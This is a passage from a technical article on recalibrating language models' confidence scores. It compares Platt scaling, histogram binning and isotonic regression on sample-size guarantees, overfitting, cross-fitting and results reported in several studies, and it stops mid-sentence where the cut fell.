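Each margin applies to a single bin. With ten bins, the chance that all ten measured accuracies are within their margins is $0.95^{10}\approx60\%$. Raising that chance to 95% with 5-point margins takes about 660 answers per bin, or 6,600 in total.

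### Two parameters instead of ten accuracies

Platt scaling estimates its slope and intercept from all the answers together, so answers at 90% confidence also help to determine the output at 95%. A standard property of logistic regression shows how much this helps. If the true curve has the assumed shape and the calibration set is not tiny, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(g(s_i)\big)}{p_i(1-p_i)}\approx\frac{2}{n},$$

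where 2 is the number of parameters. For histogram binning with $B$ bins, the same average is $B/n$. Platt scaling is therefore about as precise, on average, as histogram binning with two bins. At 70% accuracy, a typical margin of 5 points takes about 650 answers with Platt scaling and 3,200 with ten bins.

The benefit is largest for confidences that a model rarely states. The table below uses the invented set of 200 stated confidences from the discussion of round percentages. It treats the Platt outputs (with 100% clipped to 99%) as the true accuracies.

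| Stated | Answers | Standard error, one bin per value | Standard error, Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 2 | 35.2 points | 11.7 points |
| 70% | 3 | 28.9 points | 10.3 points |
| 85% | 12 | 13.9 points | 6.1 points |
| 90% | 45 | 6.9 points | 4.4 points |
| 95% | 90 | 4.4 points | 3.1 points |
| 100% | 48 | 4.3 points | 3.6 points |

Two answers at 62% give almost no information about the accuracy there, so the Platt output at 62% depends mostly on the other 198 answers. This works only if the same curve fits the whole range of confidences.

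### The error that more data does not remove

Suppose a model states 90%, 95% and 100% confidence equally often, and its accuracy at these levels is 60%, 60% and 90%. Platt scaling fits a straight line in log-odds, so its output cannot stay flat between 90% and 95% and then rise. With 100% clipped to 99%, the best Platt map outputs 0.55, 0.68 and 0.88, which gives an ECE of 0.05, and more marked answers would not reduce this error. Histogram binning with one bin per value would reach the same average error with about 45 answers in each bin, and further answers would keep reducing it.

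Kumar and colleagues describe this trade-off for a calibration error $\epsilon$, the root-mean-square gap between output and accuracy. Histogram binning needs a number of answers proportional to $B/\epsilon^2$. Fitting a smooth curve needs a number proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, but only if the chosen family of curves includes one that is accurate enough. Scaling-binning, which averages a fitted curve's outputs within bins, needs roughly $B+1/\epsilon^2$. For ten bins and an error of 0.05, these expressions come to 4,000, 400 and 410. The formulas leave out constants, so these figures show how the requirements grow, not how many answers to collect.

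The theorem for scaling-binning contains the permanent error explicitly. With enough answers, it guarantees with high probability that

$$\mathrm{CE}(\hat g)^2\le 2\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\mathrm{CE}(g)^2+\epsilon^2,$$

where CE is the calibration error, $\hat g$ is the fitted map and $\mathcal G$ is the family of curves. More answers reduce $\epsilon$, but the minimum depends only on how well the best curve in the family fits the truth. The theorem also assumes that the curves are smooth, never give two scores the same output and have a fixed number of parameters. Kumar and colleagues list isotonic regression among the methods that need few answers, but it breaks all three assumptions, so the theorem does not cover it.

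In image-recognition experiments with 100 bins, scaling-binning's calibration error was 35% lower than histogram binning's on one dataset and about 80% lower on the other. The advantage is smaller with fewer bins, and few people would use 100 for a language model's stated confidences.

### A guarantee for histogram binning

Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, proved a guarantee with actual numbers. It applies to equal-mass bins and assumes nothing about the shape of the relation between confidence and accuracy. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the output of every bin is within

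$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2B/\alpha)}{2(\lfloor n/B\rfloor-1)}}$$

of the bin's true accuracy, where $\lfloor n/B\rfloor$ is $n/B$ rounded down. With a 10% chance of failure, the formula gives these margins:

| Marked answers | Two bins | Five bins | Ten bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 14 points | 24 points | 37 points |
| 1,000 | 6 points | 11 points | 16 points |
| 5,000 | 3 points | 5 points | 7 points |

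Gupta and Ramdas suggest five bins for 1,000 answers and ten for 5,000. With a calibration set of 200 answers, the size Shen used in the study of small models, even two bins have a margin of 14 points.

Gupta and Ramdas call this guarantee *conditional calibration*, because it holds for every output at once. They also prove a weaker guarantee, *marginal calibration*, which applies to one randomly chosen new answer and allows rare outputs to be badly wrong. Suppose ten outputs are equally common, and nine are exact but the tenth is off by 30 points. The confidence is then within 10 points of the truth for 90% of answers, but the tenth output will badly mislead anyone who acts on it. With ten bins, a margin of 10 points and a 10% chance of failure, about 1,500 marked answers are enough for marginal calibration and 2,900 for conditional calibration.

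Earlier proofs needed separate data for placing the bin boundaries and for measuring the accuracies. Gupta and Ramdas avoided this split by leaving out the answers that lie exactly on the boundaries. Once the boundaries are known, the other answers in a bin behave like fresh independent draws from that range of scores, so they still give an unbiased estimate of the bin's accuracy. Zadrozny and Elkan's original method keeps the boundary answers, which widens the margin slightly. Under the earlier theory, a split calibration set would need about 17,500 answers, where 1,500 are now enough. On real credit-card default data, histogram binning reached the marginal target with 500 examples without a split and 1,000 with one.

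In the same experiments, isotonic regression and equal-width bins did well on marginal calibration but failed on conditional calibration, because some of their bins or blocks contained very few examples. Scaling-binning was nearly the best method with 1,000 examples, while histogram binning was better with 7,000. This fits the theory that a smooth curve helps most when data are scarce.

The proof assumes that scores are continuous, so no two answers have the same confidence. This is nearly true of sequence likelihoods, but stated percentages repeat. Gupta and Ramdas can remove the assumption by adding a little randomness, although answers with the same stated confidence may then get different outputs. A user could instead give each stated value its own bin before looking at any outcomes. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, proved a guarantee for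 bins fixed in advance, with a margin that depends on the number of answers in the smallest bin. If only two answers had a stated confidence of 62%, the margin would be too wide to be useful until the user merged that bin with another.

Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas also showed that no map with a continuous range of outputs can have a meaningful guarantee of this kind. Accuracy could rise and fall between any two observed scores unless we assume something about the shape of the curve. Platt scaling may be very accurate in practice, but any guarantee for it requires such an assumption.

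All these guarantees require the calibration answers and the later answers to come from the same source. They also cover only the average accuracy of the answers that receive a given confidence. A single bin needs 150 answers to meet the marginal target, but it gives every answer the same confidence.

### How quickly isotonic regression improves

Isotonic regression chooses its own blocks, so the number of blocks grows with the data. Suppose accuracy rises steadily by 30 points from the lowest score to the highest. A block containing $m$ of the $n$ answers covers $0.3m/n$ of that rise, so its flat output is wrong by up to $0.15m/n$ at its edges. Its measured accuracy also has a standard error of about $\sqrt{0.21/m}$. Larger blocks reduce the noise but make the steps coarser, and the two errors are equal when

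$$\frac{0.15\,m}{n}=\sqrt{\frac{0.21}{m}}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad m\approx(3.1\,n)^{2/3}.$$

With 200 answers, a balanced block has about 72 of them and each error is about 5 points. With 1,600 answers, the block grows to about 290 and each error falls to about 2.7 points. Halving the error takes eight times as many answers, compared with four times for Platt scaling when its assumed shape is correct. It is a standard result in statistics that the error of isotonic regression on a smoothly rising curve shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$, while the random error of Platt scaling shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$.

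The slower rate applies to the distance from the true curve, and matching that curve is a stricter requirement than calibration. A flat block is calibrated if its output equals the average accuracy of the answers in it, even if accuracy varies within the block. If a model's confidence takes only a few values, isotonic regression only has to estimate a few accuracies instead of a smooth curve, and its error shrinks at the faster $n^{-1/2}$ rate.

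van der Laan and van der Laan (2026), in *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference*, cite earlier proofs that isotonic regression achieves calibration without assumptions about the distribution of the data. But these guarantees are asymptotic, meaning that they hold as the calibration set grows without limit. Unlike the formula for histogram binning, they do not give a margin for 200 or 1,000 answers.

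### What overfitting looks like

A map overfits when it follows chance variation in the calibration set. For histogram binning, the Brier score shows the cost exactly. If a bin has true accuracy $p$ and contains $m$ calibration answers, the expected Brier scores on those answers and on new ones are

$$p(1-p)\Big(1-\frac1m\Big)\quad\text{and}\quad p(1-p)\Big(1+\frac1m\Big).$$

With 20 answers per bin and an accuracy of 70%, the map scores about 0.200 on its calibration set and 0.221 on new answers. Knowing the true accuracy would give 0.210, so the map looks better than that on the calibration set but is actually worse on new answers.

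This added error can outweigh the benefit of using bins. With 200 marked answers, ten bins give a better expected Brier score than returning the average accuracy for every answer only if the bins' true accuracies have a standard deviation of at least about 10 points. For Platt scaling, about 3 points are enough if its curve fits. Many stated confidences barely separate correct answers from wrong ones, so a small calibration set may not justify fitting more than one or two parameters.

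Isotonic regression can overfit most severely at the ends of the score range, where a single correct answer can make the top output 1. If scores have no ties and the model is right on 85% of its highest-scoring answers, this happens 85% of the time, however large the calibration set is. More data only shrinks the range of scores affected. With 200 calibration answers, about 3% of later answers get a confidence of 100%, and with 2,000, about 0.3% do. A test on 1,000 new answers after calibrating on 200 would include about thirty answers with 100% confidence. Four or five of them would be wrong, and even one wrong answer at that confidence makes the log loss infinite.

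In Khan and Misri's study, isotonic regression gave only outputs of exactly 0 or 1 on held-out answers in a group of 25 questions. The share of outputs at exactly 0 or 1 was 40% in a group of 89 questions, 7% in a group of 681, and zero in the group of 270 twelve-option questions. They suggest limiting the outputs to between 2% and 98%, which keeps the log loss finite but doesn't make the outputs more accurate.

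*Venn–Abers prediction* expresses the uncertainty by giving each new answer two probabilities, $p_0$ and $p_1$. It fits isotonic regression twice, once with the new answer added to the calibration set as wrong and once with it added as correct. For example, suppose a new answer scores higher than all six answers in the earlier set, which had outcomes 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. Plain isotonic regression outputs 1 for the new answer. The two fits give $p_0=0.5$ and $p_1=1$, and the usual formula for merging them, $p_1/(1-p_0+p_1)$, returns 0.67. According to *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees* (2015), the method was originally developed because isotonic regression often produces miscalibrated probabilities in machine learning. The pair of probabilities has a calibration guarantee. Merging them loses that guarantee, but the merged values were more accurate than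 existing methods in the paper's experiments.

Platt scaling can also produce outputs near 0 and 1 when the calibration set is very small. Only one of the 25 answers in Khan and Misri's smallest group was wrong. If the calibration set leaves out that answer, it contains only correct ones, and with targets of 0 and 1 the log loss keeps falling as the curve approaches 1 everywhere. Their plain Newton fit produced a runaway slope for a similar reason, because a confidence threshold nearly separated correct answers from wrong ones in one group. Softening the targets or penalizing extreme parameters prevents this.

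### Cross-fitting

Setting aside a separate test set to detect overfitting is expensive when marking takes expert time. *Cross-fitting*, which Spiess and colleagues used in their code experiments, uses every answer for both fitting and testing:

1. Divide the marked answers at random into five parts, called folds.
2. Fit the map on four folds and apply it to the fifth.
3. Repeat this until each fold has been the fifth one once.
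4. Compute the ECE, Brier score and log loss from all the outputs together.
5. Fit the final map on all the marked answers.

With 200 marked answers, each fit uses 160 and produces outputs for the other 40. The error measured on these outputs slightly overestimates the error of the final map, which is fitted to all 200.

Leaving out each answer when computing its confidence removes the advantage of fitting and testing on the same data. In a bin with six correct and four wrong answers, histogram binning gives all ten a confidence of 0.60, and their Brier score is 0.24. If each answer instead gets the accuracy of the other nine, the correct answers get 5/9 and the wrong ones get 6/9. The Brier score rises to 0.296 because an answer's own mark no longer moves its confidence in the right direction.

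Related answers have to stay in the same fold. If a model answers the same question ten times, for example, all ten answers belong in one fold. Otherwise the map would be tested on near-copies of the answers it was fitted on. Ten answers to one question also provide much less information than answers to ten different questions, so the sample sizes above would be too small for repeated answers.

Khan and Misri compared the error on the calibration set with the cross-fitted error. They fitted a separate map for each of four groups of questions, and averaged the ECE over the groups:

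| Map | Same answers used to fit and test | Cross-fitted, one division into folds | Cross-fitted, average of ten divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0.143 | 0.143 | – |
| Temperature scaling | 0.074 | 0.073 | 0.078 |
| Platt scaling | 0.035 | 0.078 | 0.046 |
| Histogram binning | 0.000 | 0.059 | 0.076 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.000 | 0.108 | 0.074 |

The perfect scores of histogram binning and isotonic regression disappear on held-out answers. Histogram binning scores best on the single division, but Platt scaling scores best on the average of ten. Khan and Misri report a standard deviation of 0.005 between divisions for Platt scaling, yet its two scores, 0.078 and 0.046, are more than six standard deviations apart. Chance in the division is unlikely to explain that gap, so the ranking of the maps is less certain than the small standard deviations suggest.

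### The ECE of a perfectly calibrated model

Even a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE above zero on a finite test set, because the measured accuracy in each bin differs from the true accuracy by chance. The average size of such a chance difference is about 0.8 standard errors. For $n$ test answers spread evenly over $M$ bins, with accuracies near $p$, the expected ECE is therefore about

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)M}{n}}.$$

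With ten bins and an accuracy near 70%, sampling noise alone gives a perfectly calibrated model an expected ECE of 0.08 on 200 test answers, 0.04 on 1,000 and 0.016 on 5,000. An ECE of 0.06 on 200 answers could therefore come from a model with no calibration error.

A simulation gives a more exact chance level for a particular test set. A program keeps the confidences fixed and draws new outcomes, making each answer correct with a probability equal to its confidence. It computes the ECE and repeats the process several hundred times. An ECE above 95% of the simulated values is good evidence of miscalibration. Khan and Misri ran 300 simulations for each of their groups:

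| Questions in group | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Raw ECE | Chance level, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 681 | 63.3% | 68.7% | 0.054 | 0.052 |
| 270 | 94.7% | 72.2% | 0.225 | 0.036 |
| 89 | 66.7% | 58.4% | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| 25 | 84.3% | 96.0% | 0.154 | 0.195 |

Only the group of 270 questions was clearly miscalibrated. The smallest group had an ECE of 0.154 and a gap of almost 12 points between confidence and accuracy, but a calibrated model could have had a worse ECE by chance. The ECE that a calibrated model would get by chance also depends on its confidences. It is lower for the 270 questions than for the 681, because confidences near 100% leave little room for random variation.

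A map's ECE depends partly on how many measuring bins its outputs fill, which affects comparisons between maps. A map that returns the average accuracy for every answer fills only one bin. With 200 test answers and an accuracy of 70%, its chance ECE is about 0.03, compared with 0.08 for a map whose outputs fill ten bins. The less informative map can therefore have the lower ECE even if both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score does not improve just because outputs fall into fewer bins.

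Kumar and colleagues recommend an estimator from weather forecasting that subtracts the expected noise from the squared gap in each bin. The ordinary estimator needs test answers in proportion to the number of bins, while the corrected one needs them only in proportion to the square root of that number. The corrected estimator is most useful for judging a map after recalibration, when the remaining error may be smaller than the noise.

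### Sample sizes in experiments

The common rule that isotonic regression needs about a thousand examples comes from Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, who measured how much data it and Platt scaling need. They tested older classifiers such as naive Bayes, boosted trees and support vector machines. Kull and colleagues also describe isotonic regression as prone to overfitting on smaller datasets. That risk applies to language models too, but the number of examples needed may differ, because a model that states 95% on half its answers gives isotonic regression far fewer accuracies to estimate than a classifier with thousands of different scores.

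Khan and Misri tested smaller calibration sets. They limited the number of marked answers available for fitting in each group, drew eight random samples at each size, and measured the ECE on held-out answers. Their target was 65% of the raw ECE, or about 0.093. Temperature scaling reached it with 10 answers per group, Platt scaling with 20, histogram binning with 40 and isotonic regression with 80. From 40 answers onwards, Platt scaling had a lower ECE than temperature scaling. With a limit of 320 answers per group, it had the lowest ECE of the four maps, at 0.046 compared with 0.078 for temperature scaling.

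The groups were less equal in size than the per-group numbers suggest. After a fifth of the answers were set aside for testing, the smallest group had only 20 left for fitting and the next smallest about 71, so a limit of 80 per group restricted only the two larger groups. In total, Platt scaling reached the target with about 80 marked answers, histogram binning with 140 and isotonic regression with 250.

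These totals are much smaller than the theoretical ones because the target is much easier to reach. An ECE of 0.093 still leaves an average gap of 9 points between confidence and accuracy. Much of the original error came from the twelve-option questions, where confidence was 22 points too high, and even a rough map can correct an error that large. The software supplied with Laya sets much higher minimums than Khan and Misri, requiring at least 200 answers in a group for a histogram map and 2,000 for a temperature.

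The counts also may not carry over to preference-tuned models that generate text. Laya is a 421-million-parameter encoder that reads a text and scores all the options at once without writing anything. The data are also synthetic: the language model Qwen3.8-27B wrote each question to fit a chosen label, then labelled it again without seeing that label. Khan and Misri kept only the questions on which the two labels agreed, so "correct" means agreement with Qwen, and the filter may have removed many ambiguous questions. A second language model agreed with 94% to 99% of the remaining labels, depending on the dataset. This is evidence that the labels are consistent, but people would still have to check whether they are right.

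Random folds also gave every map an advantage, because each fold contained questions from the same seven datasets. When Khan and Misri held out one dataset at a time and fitted on the other six, temperature scaling reduced the average ECE from 0.143 to 0.099, whereas on random folds it reached 0.073. With whole datasets held out, ECE fell on five of the seven and rose on two. They did not repeat this test for Platt scaling, histogram binning or isotonic regression.

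They fitted histogram binning on the original questions from four datasets, then applied it to the same questions in capital letters. Capitalising the questions raised the average ECE from 0.170 to 0.260, and this map reduced it to 0.169. A map fitted instead on marked answers to the capitalised questions reduced it to 0.116.

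## Which map has done best on language models?

Platt scaling usually had the lowest calibration error when researchers fitted several maps and tested them on new answers from the same task. Its lead over histogram binning and isotonic regression was mostly small, and some results in the one study that found a large lead are hard to explain.

### Stated confidence of two small models

The large lead comes from a study by Zhao and colleagues, who asked Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B to answer a question and then state their confidence from 0 to 99. They fitted each map on half the answers and measured ECE on the other half, with ten equal-width bins. If they used all of each dataset, the calibration sets had about 7,100 answers for PopQA (questions about more and less famous things), 7,000 for MMLU and 1,800 for NQOpen (questions people typed into Google).

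| Model and dataset | Raw ECE | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | Histogram binning | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.008 | 0.075 | 0.147 | 0.302 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.016 | 0.054 | 0.033 | 0.304 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.026 | 0.078 | 0.232 | 0.021 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.036 | 0.057 | 0.191 | 0.245 |

Platt scaling beat isotonic regression and histogram binning in all four cases. Temperature scaling did slightly better on MMLU but badly elsewhere, because the models appear to have answered only a fifth to a quarter of the PopQA and NQOpen questions correctly, and no temperature can lower high confidences that far.

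Isotonic regression and histogram binning, the two step maps, have surprisingly large errors. With thousands of marked answers and at most 100 possible confidences, both should estimate the accuracies well. Chance variation in the two halves would produce an ECE of about 0.02 on PopQA and MMLU, even if the outputs filled all ten bins. Isotonic regression had an ECE of 0.075 on PopQA and 0.078 on MMLU, and histogram binning made calibration on MMLU worse.

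A difference in accuracy between the two halves cannot explain this. If accuracy had been 20 points lower in the other half, Platt scaling would also have had an ECE of about 0.20 there, but its ECE was 0.026. Zhao and colleagues do not explain the result. A bug in how the program placed the bins or handled repeated values seems more likely than a weakness of the methods. The comparison is therefore good evidence that Platt scaling worked for these models, but weaker evidence that it beats the step maps when marked answers are plentiful.

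### Nearly equal on ECE, far apart on extreme outputs

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, tested the same four maps on five open models with 7 to 31 billion parameters. The questions came from MMLU, TruthfulQA and SQuAD 2.0, which asks about a given passage. The experimenters sampled 20 answers per question, grouped them by meaning, and computed three raw scores from the largest group:

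- *Linguistic confidence* is how sure the answer sounds. Three language models each rated the wording of one answer three times, from 0 to 100.
- *Token probability* is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, computed for each answer in the group.
- *Semantic uncertainty*, despite its name, is a confidence score: the share of the 20 answers that belong to the group.

Their main experiments used the first 30% of each dataset for fitting and the rest for testing. For TruthfulQA, that left at most about 245 marked answers for fitting.

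Yeh and colleagues represent each confidence as a beta distribution instead of a single number. Its mean $\mu$ is the average confidence, and its concentration $\kappa$ is larger when the individual ratings or probabilities agree. The calibration maps change only the mean. Their version of ECE also counts spread as error, so it can stay above zero even if every mean is right.

The second measure, *faithfulness divergence*, is the surprise at learning whether the answer was correct. It treats the distribution as a belief about the probability of correctness and updates that belief with the outcome $y$. With $\alpha=\mu\kappa$ and $\beta=(1-\mu)\kappa$, the formula is

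$$\mathrm{FD}=\kappa\cdot\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha+y,\;\beta+1-y)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)\big),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. These are the averages over all models and datasets:

| Map | ECE, linguistic | ECE, token | ECE, semantic | FD, linguistic | FD, token | FD, semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
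| None | 0.280 | 0.262 | 0.267 | 1.487 | 68.879 | 2.112 |
| Platt scaling | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.060 | 0.486 | 0.500 | 0.506 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.114 | 0.090 | 0.065 | 0.685 | 1.646 | 0.718 |
| Histogram binning | 0.110 | 0.090 | 0.060 | 0.488 | 0.514 | 0.502 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.080 | 0.547 | 0.646 | 0.520 |

Isotonic regression's ECE is only 0.005 higher than Platt scaling's for each score. The standard deviations of these ECEs, which range from 0.014 to 0.039, measure the spread across models and datasets, not across repeated runs, so they don't show whether a difference of 0.005 would persist in a new experiment.

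On faithfulness divergence, isotonic regression does clearly worse, and for token probability its result is more than three times Platt scaling's. The reason is how heavily each measure penalizes a confident error. Here are the penalties for one wrong answer, with a concentration of 20:

| Mean confidence in the wrong answer | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
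| Log loss | 1.20 | 2.30 | 4.61 |
| Faithfulness divergence | 1.1 | 4.1 | 25.9 |

Suppose isotonic regression gives 20 of 1,000 test answers a confidence of 0.99, and 17 of them are correct. The 14-point gap between confidence and accuracy affects only 2% of the answers, so it adds 0.003 to an ordinary ECE. The three wrong answers add 0.078 to the average faithfulness divergence. If the map had returned 0.85 for the same 20 answers, the three wrong ones would have added 0.008.

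Yeh and colleagues attribute isotonic regression's poor results to instability on small calibration sets. This explanation fits the method's tendency to output 0 or 1 at the ends of the range. Of the three scores, token probability is the most vulnerable to this problem because it has few ties, so a single answer can form its own block, and because its concentration can be very high when the sampled probabilities agree. The result also varied a lot between models and datasets, with a standard deviation of 1.495 around the average of 1.646. A few very bad cases may account for most of the difference.

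According to the paper's text, Platt scaling is the best map on both measures for all three scores. For semantic uncertainty, however, the paper's table shows histogram binning with the same ECE as Platt scaling and a slightly lower faithfulness divergence.

### Isotonic regression with larger calibration sets

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, used isotonic regression with more data but did not compare it with Platt scaling or histogram binning. They also changed the target that confidence should predict to the model's *expected accuracy* on a question, since a model that samples its answers may get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. They estimated expected accuracy by sampling 100 answers to each question.

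Yang and colleagues score the squared gap between the confidence and this expected accuracy. This leaves out the part of the usual Brier penalty that does not depend on the confidence, so their Brier scores are lower than those for single answers, but both versions rank maps in the same order.

The experimenters tested Olmo 3 7B, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b on seven datasets. Before answering, each model stated how likely it was to get the question right. In a separate test, the experimenters asked each model whether it could answer correctly and used the probability of "Yes" as its confidence. The number of questions available for fitting ranged from 348 for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 12,000 for the mathematics dataset MATH.

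Isotonic regression improved the Brier score in 41 of 42 cases. The exception was gpt-oss-20b's stated confidence on MATH, which was already very accurate and got slightly worse, from 0.019 to 0.022.

Some of these improvements needed very little information from the model. The table compares isotonic regression on stated confidence with a baseline that gives every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's average accuracy on the test questions. SimpleQA and TriviaQA both test factual knowledge, but SimpleQA is much harder.

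| Model and dataset | Average accuracy | Raw Brier score | After isotonic regression | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, SimpleQA | 1.9% | 0.274 | 0.014 | at most 0.019 |
| Qwen3-8B, SimpleQA | 3.1% | 0.467 | 0.027 | at most 0.030 |
| gpt-oss-20b, SimpleQA | 3.9% | 0.189 | 0.022 | at most 0.037 |
| Olmo 3 7B, TriviaQA | 48.8% | 0.272 | 0.184 | about 0.19 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 60.4% | 0.246 | 0.166 | about 0.19 |
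| gpt-oss-20b, TriviaQA | 65.1% | 0.120 | 0.081 | about 0.16 |

The last column is calculated from the published figures. The Brier score of the constant is the variance of expected accuracy between questions. This variance is at most $\bar m(1-\bar m)$, where $\bar m$ is the average accuracy, which gives the limits for SimpleQA. The TriviaQA estimates come from a baseline that outputs random numbers between 0 and 1. Its expected Brier score is $\frac13-\bar m+\bar m^2$ plus the same variance. The published baseline scores have some random error, so these estimates could be off by 0.01 or 0.02.

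On SimpleQA, a constant confidence would have achieved at least 90% of the improvement for every model. Isotonic regression is also hardly better than a constant on Olmo's TriviaQA confidences. For gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA, however, its Brier score is about half the constant's, so that model's stated confidence contained information about whether its answers were correct, and isotonic regression preserved it.

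### Low errors from maps close to a constant

The same problem could be present in the other comparisons despite a low ECE. Zhao and colleagues report only ECE for their maps, so Platt scaling may have reached 0.008 on PopQA by giving nearly every answer a confidence of about 20%.

Another experiment in the same paper shows that a lower ECE can come with a worse Brier score. The experiment lowered Llama's stated confidence on PopQA by adjusting the model's internal activations. At one strength of adjustment, the ECE was 0.020 and the Brier score was 0.161. A slightly weaker adjustment gave a higher ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146). If the model's accuracy was about 20%, giving every answer 20% confidence would have a Brier score of about 0.16, so the stated confidence at the setting with the lower ECE would be no more useful than a constant.

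Faithfulness divergence does not detect this problem either. When the concentration is large, the penalty is approximately $\frac{\mu}{2(1-\mu)}$ for a wrong answer and $\frac{1-\mu}{2\mu}$ for a correct one. If answers with mean confidence $\mu$ are correct a fraction $\mu$ of the time, the average penalty is

$$(1-\mu)\cdot\frac{\mu}{2(1-\mu)}+\mu\cdot\frac{1-\mu}{2\mu}=\frac12.$$

Because the result is the same for every $\mu$, a map that returns the average accuracy for all answers scores about 0.5, and so does a calibrated map that separates correct from wrong answers very well. Platt scaling and histogram binning scored between 0.486 and 0.514 in Yeh and colleagues' study. This suggests that their means were well calibrated, but not that they were informative.

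The raw scores contained limited information about whether an answer was correct. Averaged over the five models, linguistic confidence had an AUROC of 0.497 on SQuAD 2.0, no better than chance. Token probability and semantic uncertainty had AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.65 on every dataset. A fitted map is therefore likely to collapse to a constant for linguistic confidence on SQuAD 2.0, and less likely to do so for the other two scores.

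### Why the rankings differ

The size of the calibration set does not explain the rankings by itself. In Shen's study of small models, with only 200 answers for each fit, isotonic regression had a slightly lower average ECE than Platt scaling. In Zhao and colleagues' study, with thousands of answers for each fit, its average ECE was much higher than Platt scaling's. Size matters mainly relative to the number of distinct scores, which is small for stated percentages and large for token probabilities.

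The choice of map matters little when a model is simply far too confident, because any map that can lower its average confidence will remove most of the error. In Yeh and colleagues' study, Platt scaling reduced ECE by 0.17 to 0.21, while the three classical maps differed from one another by at most 0.005. The comparison on code revision found similarly small differences. The maps differ more only when Platt scaling's curve cannot follow the relation between score and accuracy and there are enough answers for a step map to measure that relation.

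Each map also has an advantage on the measure it minimises during fitting. Isotonic regression minimises the Brier score and Platt scaling minimises log loss, so a study that reports Brier scores will tend to favour isotonic regression more than one that reports log loss or faithfulness divergence. ECE favours neither method in this way, but it depends on how the bins are chosen.

In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) avoided bins by measuring calibration error with *smooth ECE*, which compares confidence with a smoothed accuracy curve. They applied Platt scaling, isotonic regression, temperature scaling and beta calibration to both the answer-letter probabilities and the stated confidence of Llama 3.3 70B. For MMLU, they fitted the maps on the validation questions and tested them on the test questions.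 For TruthfulQA, they divided 684 questions into ten folds, so each fit used about 616, and repeated the process 20 times.

They report that these maps substantially reduced calibration error, but they don't single out a best one. They also tested whether changes to the model still helped after recalibration. One change, *steering*, shifts the model's activations while it answers, in a direction associated with ambiguous questions. They judged it by a measure that combines calibration with the value of the decisions a user would make. Of the seven models tested, only Llama 3.3 70B still gained from steering on this measure after recalibration. Fine-tuning often improved results further even after recalibration, so it can be worth combining with a map.

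### Choosing between the maps

Platt scaling is the safest starting point when there are a few hundred marked answers. It was best or close to best in both studies here that compared it with histogram binning and isotonic regression, and its outputs are rarely extreme. It also keeps different raw scores distinct, which helps in setting a threshold if their order carries information. Its main risk is that the fitted curve has the wrong shape. Comparing the map's output with the accuracy at each common confidence can reveal this.

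Isotonic regression is more attractive when there are thousands of marked answers, especially if that check reveals a bend that Platt scaling misses. It assumes no particular curve, so users don't have to decide whether to take the logit of the score or where to clip a confidence of 100%. Yang and colleagues' results show that it can work well on both stated confidence and token probabilities. Users should limit its most extreme outputs and look at log loss as well as ECE.

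Histogram binning is a sensible choice when a model states only a few different percentages and there are many graded answers for each. Its outputs are easy to explain, and readers can judge how far to trust each one by the number of answers in its bin.

Histogram binning is the only one of the three maps that can show a fall in accuracy at the top of the scale without reversing the whole ranking. Such a fall can come from the marking rules, as when Nikas and colleagues counted a response without a valid answer and confidence as wrong with 100% confidence. If 90 of 100 properly formatted answers at 100% are correct, adding 20 failed responses reduces the accuracy at that level from 90% to 75%. Isotonic regression might then merge this group with the answers at 95%, and Platt scaling would flatten its curve for all answers. Histogram binning with one bin per value would confine the distortion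 to the answers at 100%. A better solution is to leave the failed responses out of the fit and give them a confidence of zero, since a program can recognise them without knowing the correct answer.

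## Does a map fitted on one task hold on another?

A calibration map fitted on one task usually doesn't hold on another, although it can still be better than the raw confidence. The map records how often answers with each score were correct on one set of questions. If answers with the same scores are correct at a different rate on other questions, the map is wrong there, no matter how many marked answers it was fitted on.

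A map fitted on one task remains correct on another if accuracy at each stated confidence still matches the map's output, even if the model states some confidences more often and others less. In the 100-answer example, Platt scaling mapped stated confidences of 80%, 90%, 95% and 100% to 0.51, 0.59, 0.65 and 0.77, with an average of 0.64. Suppose that on a harder task the model states 80% for 40 answers, 90% for 30, 95% for 20 and 100% for 10. The average output falls to 0.59, and if the match holds, overall accuracy is also 59%.

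The map fails when accuracy changes and the stated percentages don't. Let CE be the calibration error, the average gap between the map's outputs and the accuracy of the answers that receive them. Like the ECE in Shen's proof about temperature scaling, it cannot be smaller than the gap between overall accuracy and the average output $\bar Q$:

$$\mathrm{CE}\;\ge\;\big|\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}-\bar Q_{\text{new}}\big|.$$

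If the model states the same percentages as before, the outputs still average 0.64. With an accuracy of 0.40 on the new task, the calibration error is at least 0.24.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, extend this bound to cases where the scores change too. For a map whose average output matched the accuracy on the old task,

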